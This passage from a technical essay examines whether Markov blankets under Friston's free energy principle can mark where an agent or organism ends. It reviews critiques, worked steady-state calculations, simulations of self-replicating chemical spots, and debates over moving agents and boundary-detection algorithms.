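2. Many such lists fit the same physical system, and modellers choose among them according to their data, their question and their computing power.
3. Different choices put the blanket in different places.
4. The definition of a blanket doesn't favour any of these choices.

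So the mathematics of blankets doesn't determine where an agent ends. Anyone who says that an agent ends at a particular blanket needs a further premise to justify choosing that one.

The second premise describes ordinary scientific practice. An fMRI scanner measures activity in small blocks of brain tissue, so a model built on its data can't have a node for a single neuron, or a blanket around one. Even with better data, statisticians look for the simplest model that fits well, so they will leave a group of neurons as one node unless they need more detail to fit the data.

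### A tap on the knee

Bruineberg and colleagues illustrate the third premise with the knee-jerk reflex. In their graph, a doctor's intention causes a tap with a hammer, and the patient's intention causes a motor command from the brain. Either the tap or the command can activate neurons in the spinal cord, which make the leg move. Somebody else could also move the leg by kicking it.

If we take the motor command as the inside, Pearl's recipe gives a blanket of three nodes: the patient's intention (a parent), the spinal neurons (a child) and the hammer tap (the child's other parent). The hammer tap is therefore part of the patient's boundary. By Friston's original rule it is also a sensory state, because the doctor's intention, which is external, causes it. If we left out the children's other parents, the remaining set would no longer screen off the motor command from the hammer tap or the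 doctor's intention.

Choosing different internal states doesn't help. The Markov blanket of the spinal neurons consists of the tap, the motor command, the leg's movement and the other person's kick, so the boundary includes someone else's action but not the patient's own intention.

An obvious objection is that the graph is too coarse. The hammer strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal along a nerve to the spinal cord. If we add the nerve signal to the graph, it replaces the hammer in the blanket of the motor command, and the hammer is then outside the blanket, as we would expect.

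But the boundary moved because we added detail, and we can keep adding more. Bruineberg and colleagues cite Michael Anderson's observation that there is always a cause closer to the brain, down to the chemicals at the nearest synapse. The boundary can therefore move from the skin into the nervous system. The four-part pattern of inside, outside, inputs and outputs fits the coarse graph as well as the finer one, so we can't use it to decide where to stop.

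Friston made similar choices with his simulated soup. He found the blanket in a table of which particles influenced which others electrochemically, then attributed the blanket to the soup itself. The table leaves out the mechanical forces between the particles. Friston also had to decide how strong an influence must be to count and how many particles to treat as the inside.

### Three ways to take a blanket seriously

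Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish three positions that a defender of Friston blankets could take. A *literalist* holds that the world really is a network of blankets within blankets. The mathematics can't establish this substantial claim about reality, so the theory would have to assume it. A *realist* holds that blankets in a good model represent real borders. The realist has to explain why one model is the right guide to those borders, and once that is settled it is unclear what the blanket adds. An *instrumentalist* holds only that it is useful to model the world this way. Bruineberg and colleagues find this position less problematic but also less interesting, since a useful model doesn't settle where minds or organisms end.

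A realist who counted only the blankets of systems that minimise free energy would exclude very little. Researchers have given free-energy descriptions of enzyme reactions, the Earth's climate and the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weights that regulates the speed of a steam engine.

### The Markov blanket trick

In *The Markov Blanket Trick*, Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021) deny that the free energy principle is the general principle its supporters take it to be. The trick is to use Markov blankets to extend Bayesian inference to every domain. We take any system, find a blanket around it, call one side internal and the other external, and describe the internal side as inferring the external one. Almost anything has a blanket under some choice of variables. If we make that choice after we know how the system behaves, the description can't turn out to be false.

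In a Watt governor, weights swing outward as the engine speeds up and partly close the steam valve. We can describe the governor as inferring the engine's speed and acting to bring it back to the speed it expects. Suppose the valve sticks open and the engine settles at a much higher speed. Under the free energy principle, the "expected" speed is defined by the system's actual steady state, so we would now say that the governor expects the higher speed. Because the description fits the broken governor as well as the working one, its fit is not evidence that either of them infers anything.

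*One person's modus ponens* (2022), a reply to Raja and colleagues, accepts that their argument is valid but rejects one of its premises. The premise that a blanket can always be found does need qualifying. It is true of Pearl's blankets, but Friston's theory also requires a blanket at steady state, which some systems lack. So once the variables are fixed, the claim that a system has a blanket of Friston's kind can be false. The trick works only if we can change the variables until the claim is true.

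Models of specific brains can also fail. Bruineberg and colleagues describe a study in which Thomas Parr, Friston and others compared several models that a person's brain might use to direct their gaze. The researchers scored each model on how well it predicted brain activity and eye movements, with a penalty for complexity. Bruineberg and colleagues call this kind of work *inference with a model* and consider it one of the strongest potential applications of Friston's ideas. It doesn't need Friston blankets, unlike what they call *inference within a model*, where the theorist draws a network, marks off one part as an agent and describes that part as inferring the rest.

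### Replies from realists

One of the 35 commentaries printed with Bruineberg and colleagues' paper replies that we shouldn't expect a general theory of agents to give a single boundary. This seems right. A white blood cell and the person it belongs to both have some claim to be agents, and a theory that allowed only one of them would be worse. But the mathematics allows many more boundaries than these. As Bruineberg and colleagues point out in a draft of their paper, half a cell can have a blanket as well as a whole one. They argue there that if theorists can place blankets wherever they like, then blankets are only a tool.

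The same commentator argued that relying on auxiliary assumptions is neither arbitrary nor a reason to become an instrumentalist. To predict an eclipse, for example, astronomers need the masses and positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon as well as Newton's laws, but that is no reason to think gravity is a convenient fiction.

Whether the comparison helps depends on the added assumptions. Newton's laws still contribute a lot to a prediction after an astronomer supplies the positions. But if a biologist first decides that a cell is one organism, because of its membrane and metabolism, and then chooses variables that put a blanket there, the blanket hasn't helped to find the boundary. Bruineberg and colleagues worry that the extra assumptions may be "doing all of the interesting work", though they don't object to such assumptions in themselves.

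Other commentators defended realism directly. *Bayesian realism and structural representation* (2022) denies that treating blankets as organisms' boundaries is a mistake. It appeals to a form of structural realism, which generally holds that a successful theory can be right about how things are related even if it is wrong about what they are. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) objects to the sharp division between tools and borders and proposes a continuum instead. *Nothing but a useful tool?* adds that instrumentalism is more contentious than Bruineberg and colleagues suggest.

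The map comparison in fact helps the realist. No line runs along the ground at 500 metres, but the ground there really is 500 metres high. The mapmaker chose which heights to draw and had no say in where they fell. Similarly, a modeller chooses the variables but doesn't choose which sets of them form a blanket. In the knee example, once the nerve signal is included as a variable, the set containing the hammer is no longer a blanket of the motor command. Somebody who knows about the tap and the spinal neurons can still learn something about the command from the nerve signal, because taps of the same kind don't always produce the same signal.

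So a Pearl blanket can be a fact about the world, in the way that a correlation between height and weight is a fact about a population. This modest realism doesn't require anyone to believe that the world is made of graphs, a view Bruineberg and colleagues say they accuse nobody of holding. But it applies equally to every blanket, including the one with the hammer in it, so it doesn't make any of them the edge of an agent.

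In *The Emperor Is Naked*, their response to commentators, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) organise the debate around three questions: whether Friston blankets are just Pearl blankets, what they commit us to believing about reality, and what they can explain. They end by criticising the indiscriminate use of both Markov blankets and the free energy principle. They had originally concluded that realists need further metaphysical assumptions if they treat claims about Friston blankets as claims about the world, so a commentator who supplies and defends such assumptions is doing what they asked for.

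### Choosing the simplest division

In a 2019 paper that Bruineberg and colleagues quote, Ramstead, Friston and others described themselves as "letting the biological systems carve out their own boundaries". Six years later, Beck and Ramstead conceded that blankets alone can't do this. They write that the definition is too broad to be useful in practice, because every microscopic element has a blanket at every moment. The number of blankets also grows combinatorially with the number of parts.

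Many theorists had dealt with this problem by also requiring that the same elements make up the thing and its blanket over time. Beck and Ramstead object that this rule is still too permissive, because any connected piece of a fuse would count as a thing, whatever its temperature and whether or not it was burning.

They propose instead to apply Occam's razor to the whole system, choosing the division that allows the simplest description of how everything moves and changes. They have built a detection algorithm on this rule.

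Suppose two toy trains of ten wagons each run on separate tracks. We could group the wagons by train, or we could group the front half of the first train with the back half of the second and put the remaining wagons in another group. The second grouping also has a blanket, because the wagons next to each cut screen off the ones further away. But if we group by train, each group has one position and one speed, so four numbers describe all the motion. Each mixed group needs two positions and two speeds, which makes eight numbers in total, and we would also need a rule to explain why half of each group always keeps pace with half of the other.

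Simplicity is a sensible rule that rejects many silly divisions. But it is an extra premise that the definition of a blanket doesn't contain, so relying on it concedes Bruineberg and colleagues' main point. The modeller also still has to choose what a description must account for, and how accurately, before asking which one is simplest. An engineer who wants to know why the couplings rattle needs a position for every wagon, and for that purpose the simplest adequate description may treat each wagon as a separate thing. Whether different observers would settle on the same simple description is a question for the theory of natural abstractions. Beck and Ramstead themselves want the resulting divisions to largely agree with human intuition, which is a standard from outside the mathematics.

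### Which claims need a unique boundary

Many claims about statistical boundaries don't depend on there being a unique boundary. Given a list of variables and their probabilities, the claim that a membrane lets through 0.05 bits of infiltration per step is either true or false, however many other boundaries there are. The same goes for the claim that a cell's internal states carry information about what is outside it. That claim and a similar one about the whole animal can both be true. Researchers can also compare candidate boundaries to find which leaks least, as long as they use the same variables for all of them.

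Claims about where *the* agent ends are harder to defend. Hohwy's claim that "the agent disappears" if the Markov blanket breaks down makes sense only if we have already identified one blanket as the agent's, because a corpse still has many blankets. The arguments on both sides about Otto's notebook also assume that the agent's blanket has already been identified. Anyone who wants to count the agents in a room by counting blankets will also need a rule for which blankets to count.

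Simplicity could be that rule, but someone would have to argue that the simplest way to divide up the world's motions also separates agents from their surroundings. The two divisions can differ. For many purposes, the simplest description of a cyclist's movement down a road treats the rider and the bicycle as one object, although only the rider has a goal.

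## Whether organism-like systems really have Markov blankets

Given a list of variables and their probabilities, we can check whether a border is a Markov blanket. In 2013, Friston expected that most things would have one. Forces and chemical reactions act over short distances, so the inside and the outside of a thing seldom influence each other directly. He concluded from this that their states are independent given the states in between.

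Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, point out that this runs together two conditions:

- No direct links: internal and external states are missing from each other's equations of motion, and the other two arrows that the four-part pattern forbids are missing too.
- Independence at steady state: once the system has settled down, internal and external states are independent given the present sensory and active states.

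They prove that neither condition implies the other. In one counterexample, each of the four parts is a single variable that decays at rate 1, and all the permitted links have a strength of −2/3. In the steady state they calculate, the inside and the outside still have a correlation of about 0.15 given both border variables. In another counterexample, the inside and the outside influence each other directly, but the other influences cancel the effect, so the two are still independent given the border variables.

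### A border that forgets

Three variables are enough to see how the independence fails. Let e be the brightness of a scene, b the activity of a receptor, and i the activity of a nerve cell that the receptor feeds. Each is measured from its average, so all three can be negative:

de/dt = −e + noise

db/dt = −b + e + noise

di/dt = −i + b + noise

The three noise sources are independent and equally strong, each with variance 2 per unit of time. Because e and i are not directly linked, any relation between i and the scene comes through b.

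At the steady state the variances and covariances stop changing, which gives one equation for each. Decay shrinks the variance of e at a rate of 2 var(e) and noise adds 2, so var(e) = 1. The covariance of e and b shrinks at a rate of 2 cov(e, b) and grows at a rate of var(e), so it settles at 1/2. Continuing in this way gives var(b) = 3/2, cov(i, e) = 1/4 and cov(i, b) = 7/8. What remains between i and e once we know b is

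cov(i, e | b) = cov(i, e) − cov(i, b) cov(b, e) / var(b) = 1/4 − (7/8 × 1/2) / (3/2) = −1/24 ≈ −0.04.

This isn't zero, because i responds to recent values of b as well as its present value. Suppose b is at its average but i is high. Then b was probably higher a moment ago and has since fallen, which is more likely if the scene is dark. So i carries information about e that the present value of b does not. The memory objection therefore applies even to this system, which has no special memory store.

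The leak here is only about 0.001 bits. But if we triple the strength of both links, the correlation between i and e given b goes from −0.04 to −0.36, and the leak grows to about 0.1 bits. The direction of the arrows also matters. If b drives both i and e with strength 1, and neither affects b, the correlation given b is 0.2, because i and e both still depend on earlier values of b.

Now suppose instead that the influences are mutual and equal, with e and b affecting each other with strength 1/2, and b and i doing the same. (Above about 0.71 there is no steady state, because the feedback outgrows the decay.) Then cov(i, e) = 1/2, cov(i, b) = cov(b, e) = 1 and var(b) = 2, so

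cov(i, e | b) = 1/2 − (1 × 1) / 2 = 0.

The independence is exact for any strength that allows a steady state. A system like this is at equilibrium, so a film of it would look the same run backwards. The probability of each state depends on an energy, which is the sum of two parts, one for the inside and the border and one for the border and the outside. With the border fixed, the probability is a product of two factors, one from each part of the energy, so the inside and the outside are independent.

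Living things aren't like this. A receptor responds to a lamp without making the lamp brighter, and the steady states in Friston's theory are non-equilibrium.

### How special the exceptions are

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, studied linear systems of this kind in general. When the links are very weak, the inside and the outside are nearly independent given the border. Slightly stronger links break this independence, unless the effects of different links happen to cancel. Aguilera and colleagues conclude that only a narrow range of parameters gives an exact blanket.

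Aguilera and colleagues found a second requirement even harder to meet. In Friston's equations, Q produces a circulation among equally probable states. Connecting the average push on a system with free energy requires assuming that this circulation doesn't couple certain parts. In the version they examined most closely, this means that if one part influences another, the second must influence the first equally. Each part of an organism could still be away from equilibrium internally, but perception and action could not be one-way.

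Biehl and colleagues had noticed a related problem. In one published version of the assumptions, sensory states can no longer influence internal states directly, and active states can no longer influence external ones. The four parts then form a chain, and it is hard to see why we should call one of the middle parts "sensory".

Both critiques also challenge the step from blankets to inference. Biehl and colleagues found an error in the 2013 proof that internal states encode correct beliefs. Friston had shown that changing the internal and active states does not change the mismatch between the belief and the correct distribution, and had inferred that the mismatch was at its minimum and therefore zero. But a constant mismatch can have any size, and Biehl and colleagues give examples in which it is arbitrarily large. Later versions attach the belief to the *expected* internal state for each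 state of the blanket. This avoids the counterexamples, but the expected internal state can be worked out from the blanket alone, so it is unclear why the belief should belong to the internal states rather than to the blanket.

Aguilera and colleagues object that the average push on external states, which the theory gives for each state of the blanket, doesn't determine how the most likely external state moves. The two differ because the blanket is also moving and subject to noise. In their simulations of systems with weak random links, the path predicted from the average push diverged from the actual path, even with very little noise. They compare the theory's result to the claim that a population's behaviour maximises fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what any particular animal will do next.

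Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) reply to the first critique in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*. They accept that neither of the two conditions implies the other, and say that the theory applies only where both hold. This protects the theory from the counterexamples but narrows its scope.

How often do both conditions hold? Heins and Da Costa agree with Aguilera and colleagues that missing links are not enough, and give the exact extra condition for a common class of Gaussian steady states:

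Q_ηs H_sμ = 0

The first factor measures how strongly the circulation couples the outside to each sensory state, and the second measures whether that sensory state still depends on the inside, given everything else. The product sums over the sensory states, so it must be zero if at least one factor is zero for every sensory state. In a large system where each part interacts with only a few neighbours, most of these factors are zero, and Heins and Da Costa expect the product to vanish with high probability.

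That would make blankets common in organisms, which are large and built from local interactions. But the estimate assumes that the positions of the nonzero numbers are unrelated. In a thin membrane, the receptors that touch the outside are often the same ones that affect the inside, so the nonzero numbers may well coincide. Heins and Da Costa themselves say that whether this assumption is fair depends on what real systems are like, and that it should be checked in realistic models.

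Another possible objection is that linear systems are too simple, so Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022) tested two nonlinear ones in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*. The first was a pair of coupled Lorenz systems, each a chaotic system of three variables. Friston and others had found a blanket between them after approximating their true distribution with a bell curve, but hadn't claimed that the true distribution had one. Aguilera and colleagues simulated ten million trajectories without that approximation and found that the conditional mutual information was clearly above that of an uncoupled pair.

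The second was a network of six units, each either +1 or −1, with no direct link between inside and outside. It is small enough to calculate the probabilities exactly. When the links were symmetric, the conditional mutual information was zero. With 10,000 random sets of asymmetric links, it tended to be larger the further the network was from equilibrium. This counts against living things having Markov blankets, since they are also out of equilibrium. But six variables is very few, and Aguilera and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for larger systems.

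### Conditioning on the border's whole history

The other main reply is to stop relying on the boundary's present state. *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (Sakthivadivel, 2022) calls the critique mathematically correct but not fatal. It conjectures that the theory recovers its scope if it describes *paths*, the whole course of each variable over time, and adds that the theory offers little insight into linear systems because they "are not interesting".

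In the path-based version of the theory, Friston and colleagues require the internal path to be independent of the external path given the blanket's path. The receptor meets this condition. A complete record of b includes everything that has ever driven i except the nerve cell's own noise, which is unrelated to the scene. Conditioning on that record therefore changes the covariance from −0.04 to exactly zero.

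Beck and Ramstead, who defend the theory, accept that systems with the right pattern of links don't generally have a blanket at steady state. They argue that the path version always holds, because once the border's path is known, it acts like an external force on two separate systems. But their equations don't guarantee this, because they allow the inside and the outside to push the same border variable, which makes that variable a collider. If we know how the border moved and how hard the outside pushed, we can estimate how hard the inside pushed, so the two sides aren't independent given the border's path.

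The symmetric example has this problem. There, i and e are independent given the present value of the border b, but given the whole past of b their covariance is about −0.05. The four-part pattern avoids this because the outside acts only on sensory states and the inside only on active ones. If the noise is also independent and there is no shared information at the start, the path version holds.

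The drawback is that the independence now follows from the arrows and the noise, so if we find it in an organism, we learn only that the arrows are right. They are also right for many things nobody would call agents, such as a block of rock surrounded by a thick enough layer of rock.

The screening also now depends on a record of the border's states over time, most of which is gone at any one moment, so an organism never has the whole border at once. The positions of all the molecules in a cell's membrane at one instant, for example, would not contain that record. Friston and colleagues replace the record with the border's present state, velocity, acceleration and so on, from which one can reconstruct nearby parts of the path. This requires smooth noise, and in nonlinear systems it is accurate only over short times.

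The earlier results about internal states moving toward more probable states relied on a steady state, so the path version needs its own account of how internal states encode beliefs. Friston and colleagues build one from the most likely internal path for each path of the blanket. This account does not show that a thing's present surface separates it statistically from its surroundings, as was originally claimed.

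### A test on self-replicating spots

These arguments do not establish how large the dependence is in an organism-like system. Pearson measured it in simulated chemical spots that grow, divide, compete and die (*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, 2026).

The spots come from two chemicals that spread over a surface. One, with concentration u, is a kind of food. The other, with concentration v, turns food into more of itself:

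∂u/∂t = D_u ∇²u − uv² + F(1 − u)

∂v/∂t = D_v ∇²v + uv² − (F + k)v

The first term in each line is diffusion and the second is the reaction. The last terms resupply the food at rate F and remove the second chemical, v, at rate F + k. Pearson found in 1993 that these rules produce spots of high v that split in two. In the crowded conditions of the new test, the spots also deprive one another of food.

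Nothing in the equations labels a spot, so Pearson first had to outline them. A program took every pixel where v was above a threshold, marked the peaks, and drew a line between neighbouring peaks along the valley that separates them. It then merged pieces that overlapped too much to be separate spots. A typical spot had a radius of about 20 pixels on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024. For each spot Pearson recorded:

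- Inside: the average of v in the spot's core, away from its edge.
- Outside: the average of v in a ring 24 pixels wide just beyond the edge.
- Border: the *flux* of each chemical, which is the net amount diffusing across the edge.

The main run gave 96,315 observations, each of one spot in one of 500 snapshots. Three further sets of simulations gave about 1.4 million more.

The border met some of Friston's other criteria fairly well. A spot moved only about 3% of its radius in the time it takes the chemical background to settle. Food always flowed in and the other chemical, v, always flowed out, which resembles a division into inputs and outputs. Pearson gives these flow directions little weight, because a spot is by definition a place with a lot of v and little food, and chemicals diffuse from high concentration to low.

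The test of independence went worse. Accounting for a blanket should remove all the correlation between the inside and the outside. In the main run, that correlation was −0.24, and it was still −0.19 after removing the part that a linear rule could predict from the flux. Accounting for flux therefore removed about 38% of the shared variance (the square of the correlation), and up to 40% in the other sets.

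A linear test can miss more complicated relationships, so Pearson also estimated mutual information. The results are in nats, the natural-logarithm unit, and one nat is about 1.44 bits:

| What we know about the border | Dependence between inside and outside (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| Flux of both chemicals | 0.130 |
| Concentration of both chemicals at the edge | 0.061 |

Knowing the flux made the inside and the outside *more* dependent, by about 73%. The dependence increased in all 20 random samples that Pearson drew from the main run.

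The reason is that flux is a collider. Diffusion across an edge depends on the difference between the concentrations on either side. If we know that the difference is 3 and that the inside is at 5, the outside must be at 2, even if the two are otherwise independent. The real flux depends on concentrations close to the edge rather than on these averages, so the same effect is weaker. Knowing the concentration at the edge, which isn't a difference between the two sides, did lower the dependence, but only by about a fifth.

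Pearson kept flux as the official border because choosing whichever variable gave the best result would have been a version of the Markov blanket trick. That is a fair rule for a test, but conditioning on a difference is expected to create dependence, so the rise to 0.130 is better evidence about flux than about spots. The dependence of 0.061 that remains after conditioning on the concentration at the edge is stronger evidence against a thin blanket.

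The dependence also remained when Pearson accounted for crowding, when each spot was compared only with itself at other times, and when the spots were outlined by a second method that didn't use valleys between peaks. But adding the spot's size and shape to the linear test reversed the correlation to about +0.25. Pearson attributes this to the close relation between size and flux, which makes it hard to adjust for one without distorting the other. With the second outlining method, the linear correlation was only −0.07 once touching spots were included.

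### A border one radius thick

Pearson then asked how much of the surrounding field one would have to know before the inside became independent of whatever lay beyond. An early attempt appeared to succeed at once, but the "border" had overlapped the ring that served as the outside, so it already contained most of the answer. Pearson therefore took a band of a given width around each spot and measured the outside in a further ring beyond the band. As a control, the same test was run on disks of the same size in places with no spot. The table gives the dependence in nats once we know the flux and the average concentrations in the band:

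| | No band | 8 pixels | 16 pixels | 24 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Disks with no spot | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

(True values can't be negative, so the negative figures are estimation error. With no band, the figure for spots is higher than the earlier 0.130 because Pearson measured the outside in a slightly different way.)

A band about one radius thick therefore screens off the inside, which fits what we saw with the receptor. A thin border soon loses the traces of what crossed it, but chemicals take time to diffuse through a thick band, so the band still holds traces of what crossed recently. Distance may also explain some of the result, because the outer ring is further away when the band is wider, and most of the dependence was already within one radius of the edge.

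Either way, the screening is not evidence that spots infer anything, because it also works for disks that contain no spot, and does so at 16 pixels rather than 24. It is a property of chemicals that spread by diffusion. The spots add only the extra 8 pixels over which their influence persists, which makes them harder to screen off than empty space.

Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots, treating the inside as encoding a belief about the outside. Averaged over 689 divisions, it rose before a spot divided and fell afterwards, a pattern one might hope to see in a living thing. But a much simpler measure, the difference between a spot's profile and the average profile, followed almost the same curve. The free energy was nearly equal to how unusual the spot's flux was, and it can be calculated whether or not the spot is inferring anything. Its rise and fall is therefore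 weak evidence of inference, since it would have looked the same without any.

Reducing the inside and the outside to one average each is one of Pearson's less serious simplifications. Averaging can't create information, so if the averages are dependent given the border, the full states must be at least as dependent. This assumes that the outlines themselves don't introduce a relationship, though Pearson could not fully rule out that they do. Reducing the border to two numbers is more serious, because a richer description might screen the inside from the outside much better. Pearson also did not test the border's history, which leaves the path version untested. Finally, the equations contain no noise, whereas Friston's theory assumes some.

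The spots also come from one chemical model with one setting of its parameters. A spot's boundary is a line that a program drew across a continuous field, and unlike a cell's membrane, it does not control what passes through it. The spots therefore don't show that cells lack thin blankets. But they persist, reproduce and interact only with their immediate surroundings, which by Friston's original argument should be enough for them to have Markov blankets.

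## Whether a boundary can follow a moving agent and be found in data

Pearson's spots barely moved, and a program redrew their outlines in every snapshot. A grasshopper moves much further, and its path depends on what it meets. Demski's *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (November 2023) presents Sam Eisenstat's argument that no Markov blanket can contain such an agent and nothing else.

The argument starts from a causal graph of the physical world, in which each node stands for the contents of one small region of space at one moment. A *structural blanket* is a fixed set of nodes that divides the graph into an inside and an outside. It can surround a stone, because the stone occupies the same regions at every moment. It can also surround a train that keeps to its timetable, because we know in advance which regions the train will occupy and when.

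Now suppose that a grasshopper sits in the middle of three cells. A shadow will fall on the left or the right, and the grasshopper will hop to the other side. We have to choose which cells to count as inside after the hop:

| Cells inside | If it hops left | If it hops right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | grasshopper | air |
| Right | air | grasshopper |
| Both | grasshopper and air | grasshopper and air |
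| Neither | nothing | nothing |

No set of cells we choose contains only the grasshopper in both cases, and each further hop makes this worse. After ten one-cell hops along a line, the grasshopper may be in any of 11 cells, so a set certain to contain it also contains ten cells of air.

Demski calls it a mathematical error to wait and see which way the grasshopper goes before drawing the boundary, because whether a set is a blanket depends on the probabilities in a model before we learn the values of its variables. If we already knew the contents of every cell, looking at one would give us no new information about another, so any set would be a blanket. We could instead draw a graph with one node for the grasshopper at each moment, wherever it is. But we would have to find the grasshopper before we could draw that graph, so we wouldn't need a blanket to find it.

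Biehl had described the same difficulty in 2017, for worlds like the Game of Life. A thing varies "in value only" if it occupies the same variables in every possible history, and "in extent" if it occupies different variables in different histories. Biehl and Polani therefore identify an agent with a pattern of particular values at particular places and times, rather than with a set of variables. The grasshopper that goes left and the grasshopper that goes right are two patterns, each occupying a definite set of places and times.

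Roughly, a pattern performs an action if another pattern could have been in the same place, with the same surroundings, and continued differently. Biehl and Polani call the action an *extent action* when the two patterns continue in different places. The grasshopper's hop is an extent action if the shadow has already passed and the two histories still differ only in the grasshopper's nerves. This avoids Eisenstat's problem, but someone must first decide which patterns count as things. Biehl and Polani also had no information measures for extent actions, so their account doesn't yet offer anything like infiltration for an agent that moves.

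### Variables that go where the agent goes

John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, replied to Demski that the argument applies only to structural blankets. The general definition of a Markov blanket requires random variables, which need not belong to fixed places. Demski's examples are the temperature of the skin and the light falling on it, wherever the skin is. Similarly, "the brightness at the grasshopper's eye" depends on the left cell in one history and on the right cell in another, but it is the same variable in both.

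Demski at first marked the whole post as no longer endorsed, but later added a narrower note about having needlessly assumed that blankets must fit neatly onto a causal model.

Critch's definition, which was Demski's main target, already allowed for movement. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* describes the concept as an "approximate directed (dynamic) Markov blanket". Critch computes the border from the full state of the world, so the border can lie in different cells in different states.

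Wentworth then objected that defining the brightness at the eye requires a rule that finds the eye in any state of the world, and anyone who has such a rule seems to have located the agent already. He still thought that agents' boundaries are basically Markov blankets, but that the simplest version of the idea doesn't account for where the agent is. Demski disagreed, because someone can know that skin temperature and a few other variables form a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

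Both are right, about different tasks. We can use the variable without knowing where the agent is, but to define it we need a rule for finding the agent. The blanket condition doesn't supply that rule and can only test the ones we propose, so finding agents becomes a search through possible rules.

Giving up structural blankets also makes it harder to tell inputs from outputs. In the physical graph, we can distinguish them by the arrows at each border node. The brightness at the eye isn't a node in that graph, so it has no arrows. Demski wants an agent's boundary to have inputs and outputs, but found it hard to see how to recover them from variables unrelated to a causal graph.

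### Causal models at a higher level

Another participant in the discussion suggested a second causal model, whose variables are functions of the physical ones. Abstract variables like these don't always make sense as causes. The post *but where do the variables of my causal model come from* gives the example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of two kinds that have opposite effects on heart disease. A diet can raise the total by adding either kind, so raising total cholesterol has no single effect on heart disease, although raising one particular kind does.

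The post explains a condition that rules out such variables, from a 2017 paper by Rubenstein and others. Let τ be the rule that calculates the higher-level variables from the complete physical state x. Let ω be the rule that translates each physical intervention i, such as a change of diet, into a higher-level one. The two models agree if, for every intervention we allow,

P(y | do(ω(i))) = P(τ(x) = y | do(i))

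where "do" marks an intervention. In words, we must get the same probabilities whether we intervene physically and then calculate the higher-level result, or translate the intervention first and use the higher-level model. Every higher-level intervention must also correspond to something that we could physically do.

We could increase the brightness at the grasshopper's eye by switching on a lamp or by pulling a leaf aside. If a hop is equally likely either way, the brightness at the eye passes this test and can have arrows of its own. But we could also carry the grasshopper into the sun, which changes where it will land when it hops. The higher-level model then needs a separate variable for the grasshopper's location, or we have to exclude this intervention.

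*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) excludes an intervention in a similar case. Its physical model contains an object's speed, height and mass, and its higher-level model describes the object's energy. Changing only the mass changes the energy by an amount that depends on the speed and height, so it doesn't set the energy to a particular value. The higher-level model is still useful if we don't allow interventions on the mass.

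This answers Demski's worry about inputs and outputs, provided we already have suitable variables and have decided which interventions matter. It doesn't find the variables, and the cholesterol post sets aside the practical question of how to search for them.

### Labels that change over time

Beck and Ramstead search for moving boundaries in data. They measure many small elements, such as the temperature at each point along a fuse, and label each one at every moment as inside, border or outside. Because the labels can change, the boundary can move while the elements stay in place.

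The algorithm also estimates a few summary variables for each of the three groups. With i for the inside, b for the border, e for the outside, and a prime for the next step, they change as follows (leaving out constants):

i′ = A₁i + A₂b + noise

b′ = A₃i + A₄b + A₅e + noise

e′ = A₆b + A₇e + noise

The outside doesn't appear in the first line, and the inside doesn't appear in the last. Our measurements at an element depend only on the summary variables of its current group. An element moving from inside to outside must first become part of the border.

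To fit the model, the algorithm estimates the summary variables given the current estimate of the labels, then improves the labels given those variables, and repeats. Different runs can end with different labels, so Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each system and show the run with the highest *evidence lower bound*, a score that rewards a good fit and penalises complexity. This score builds their preference for simple divisions into the calculation.

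They first tried it on Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls in which a ball that swings in from one end knocks a ball out at the other. An older method, based on the forces between the balls and with fixed labels, always found one object centred on the middle ball, however many balls were swinging. The new algorithm usually found one of two divisions:

- The inside is whichever balls are swinging, on either side, and the outside is the balls that hang nearly still. Balls become the border only briefly, when they collide, so most of the time no ball has that label.
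- The border is the still balls. A ball that swings out on one side is the inside, and a ball that swings out on the other side is the outside.

Beck and Ramstead say that these match the two ways people see the cradle, as one pendulum or as two interacting groups of balls. That counts in favour of the algorithm as a model of perception. But the algorithm gives two answers to the question of where the object ends, and the border in the first answer usually has no physical location.

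The fuse is a closer match to the grasshopper. In the simulations, the speed of the flame and whether it goes out depend on how much fuel and oxygen it meets, so no fixed set of places and times contains the flame in every run. Beck and Ramstead used 200 runs, each measured at 200 places and 800 moments. The algorithm labelled the flame as the inside and its front and back edges as the border. In one run where the flame went out, the inside and border labels disappeared with it. Friston, the theory's founder, had denied in 2013 that a candle flame has a blanket, so this extends the theory to a case he had excluded.

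Two details complicate the result. The flame's position, which is the information Wentworth thought was missing, showed up mainly in the summary variables for the outside, while those for the inside tracked only the heat released. Some runs also produced what Beck and Ramstead call less sensible solutions, in which the inside was the burned fuse behind the flame and the border was sometimes the region giving off heat. These runs were rejected because they scored lower.

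The third system was a single point that follows the Lorenz equations. It circles one centre for a while, then crosses over and circles another. The algorithm labelled the point "inside" near one centre, "outside" near the other and "border" while it crossed. Beck and Ramstead interpret this as a change of phase, like water freezing. The labels are a reasonable way to divide up the motion, but the system has only one element, so it never has one part inside and another outside at the same time. The algorithm can therefore return all three labels even when there is no boundary between a thing and its surroundings.

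Finally, they simulated particles that attract and repel one another until a random soup forms something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane. They allowed the algorithm up to 11 objects and it used five: the disordered soup, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. The two membranes are stages of the same membrane, and the two nuclei are stages of the same nucleus. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane also kept switching between objects. The algorithm therefore sorts matter by its current behaviour, so a part gets a new label when its behaviour changes. Following one agent as it grows would require a further rule to link the stages.

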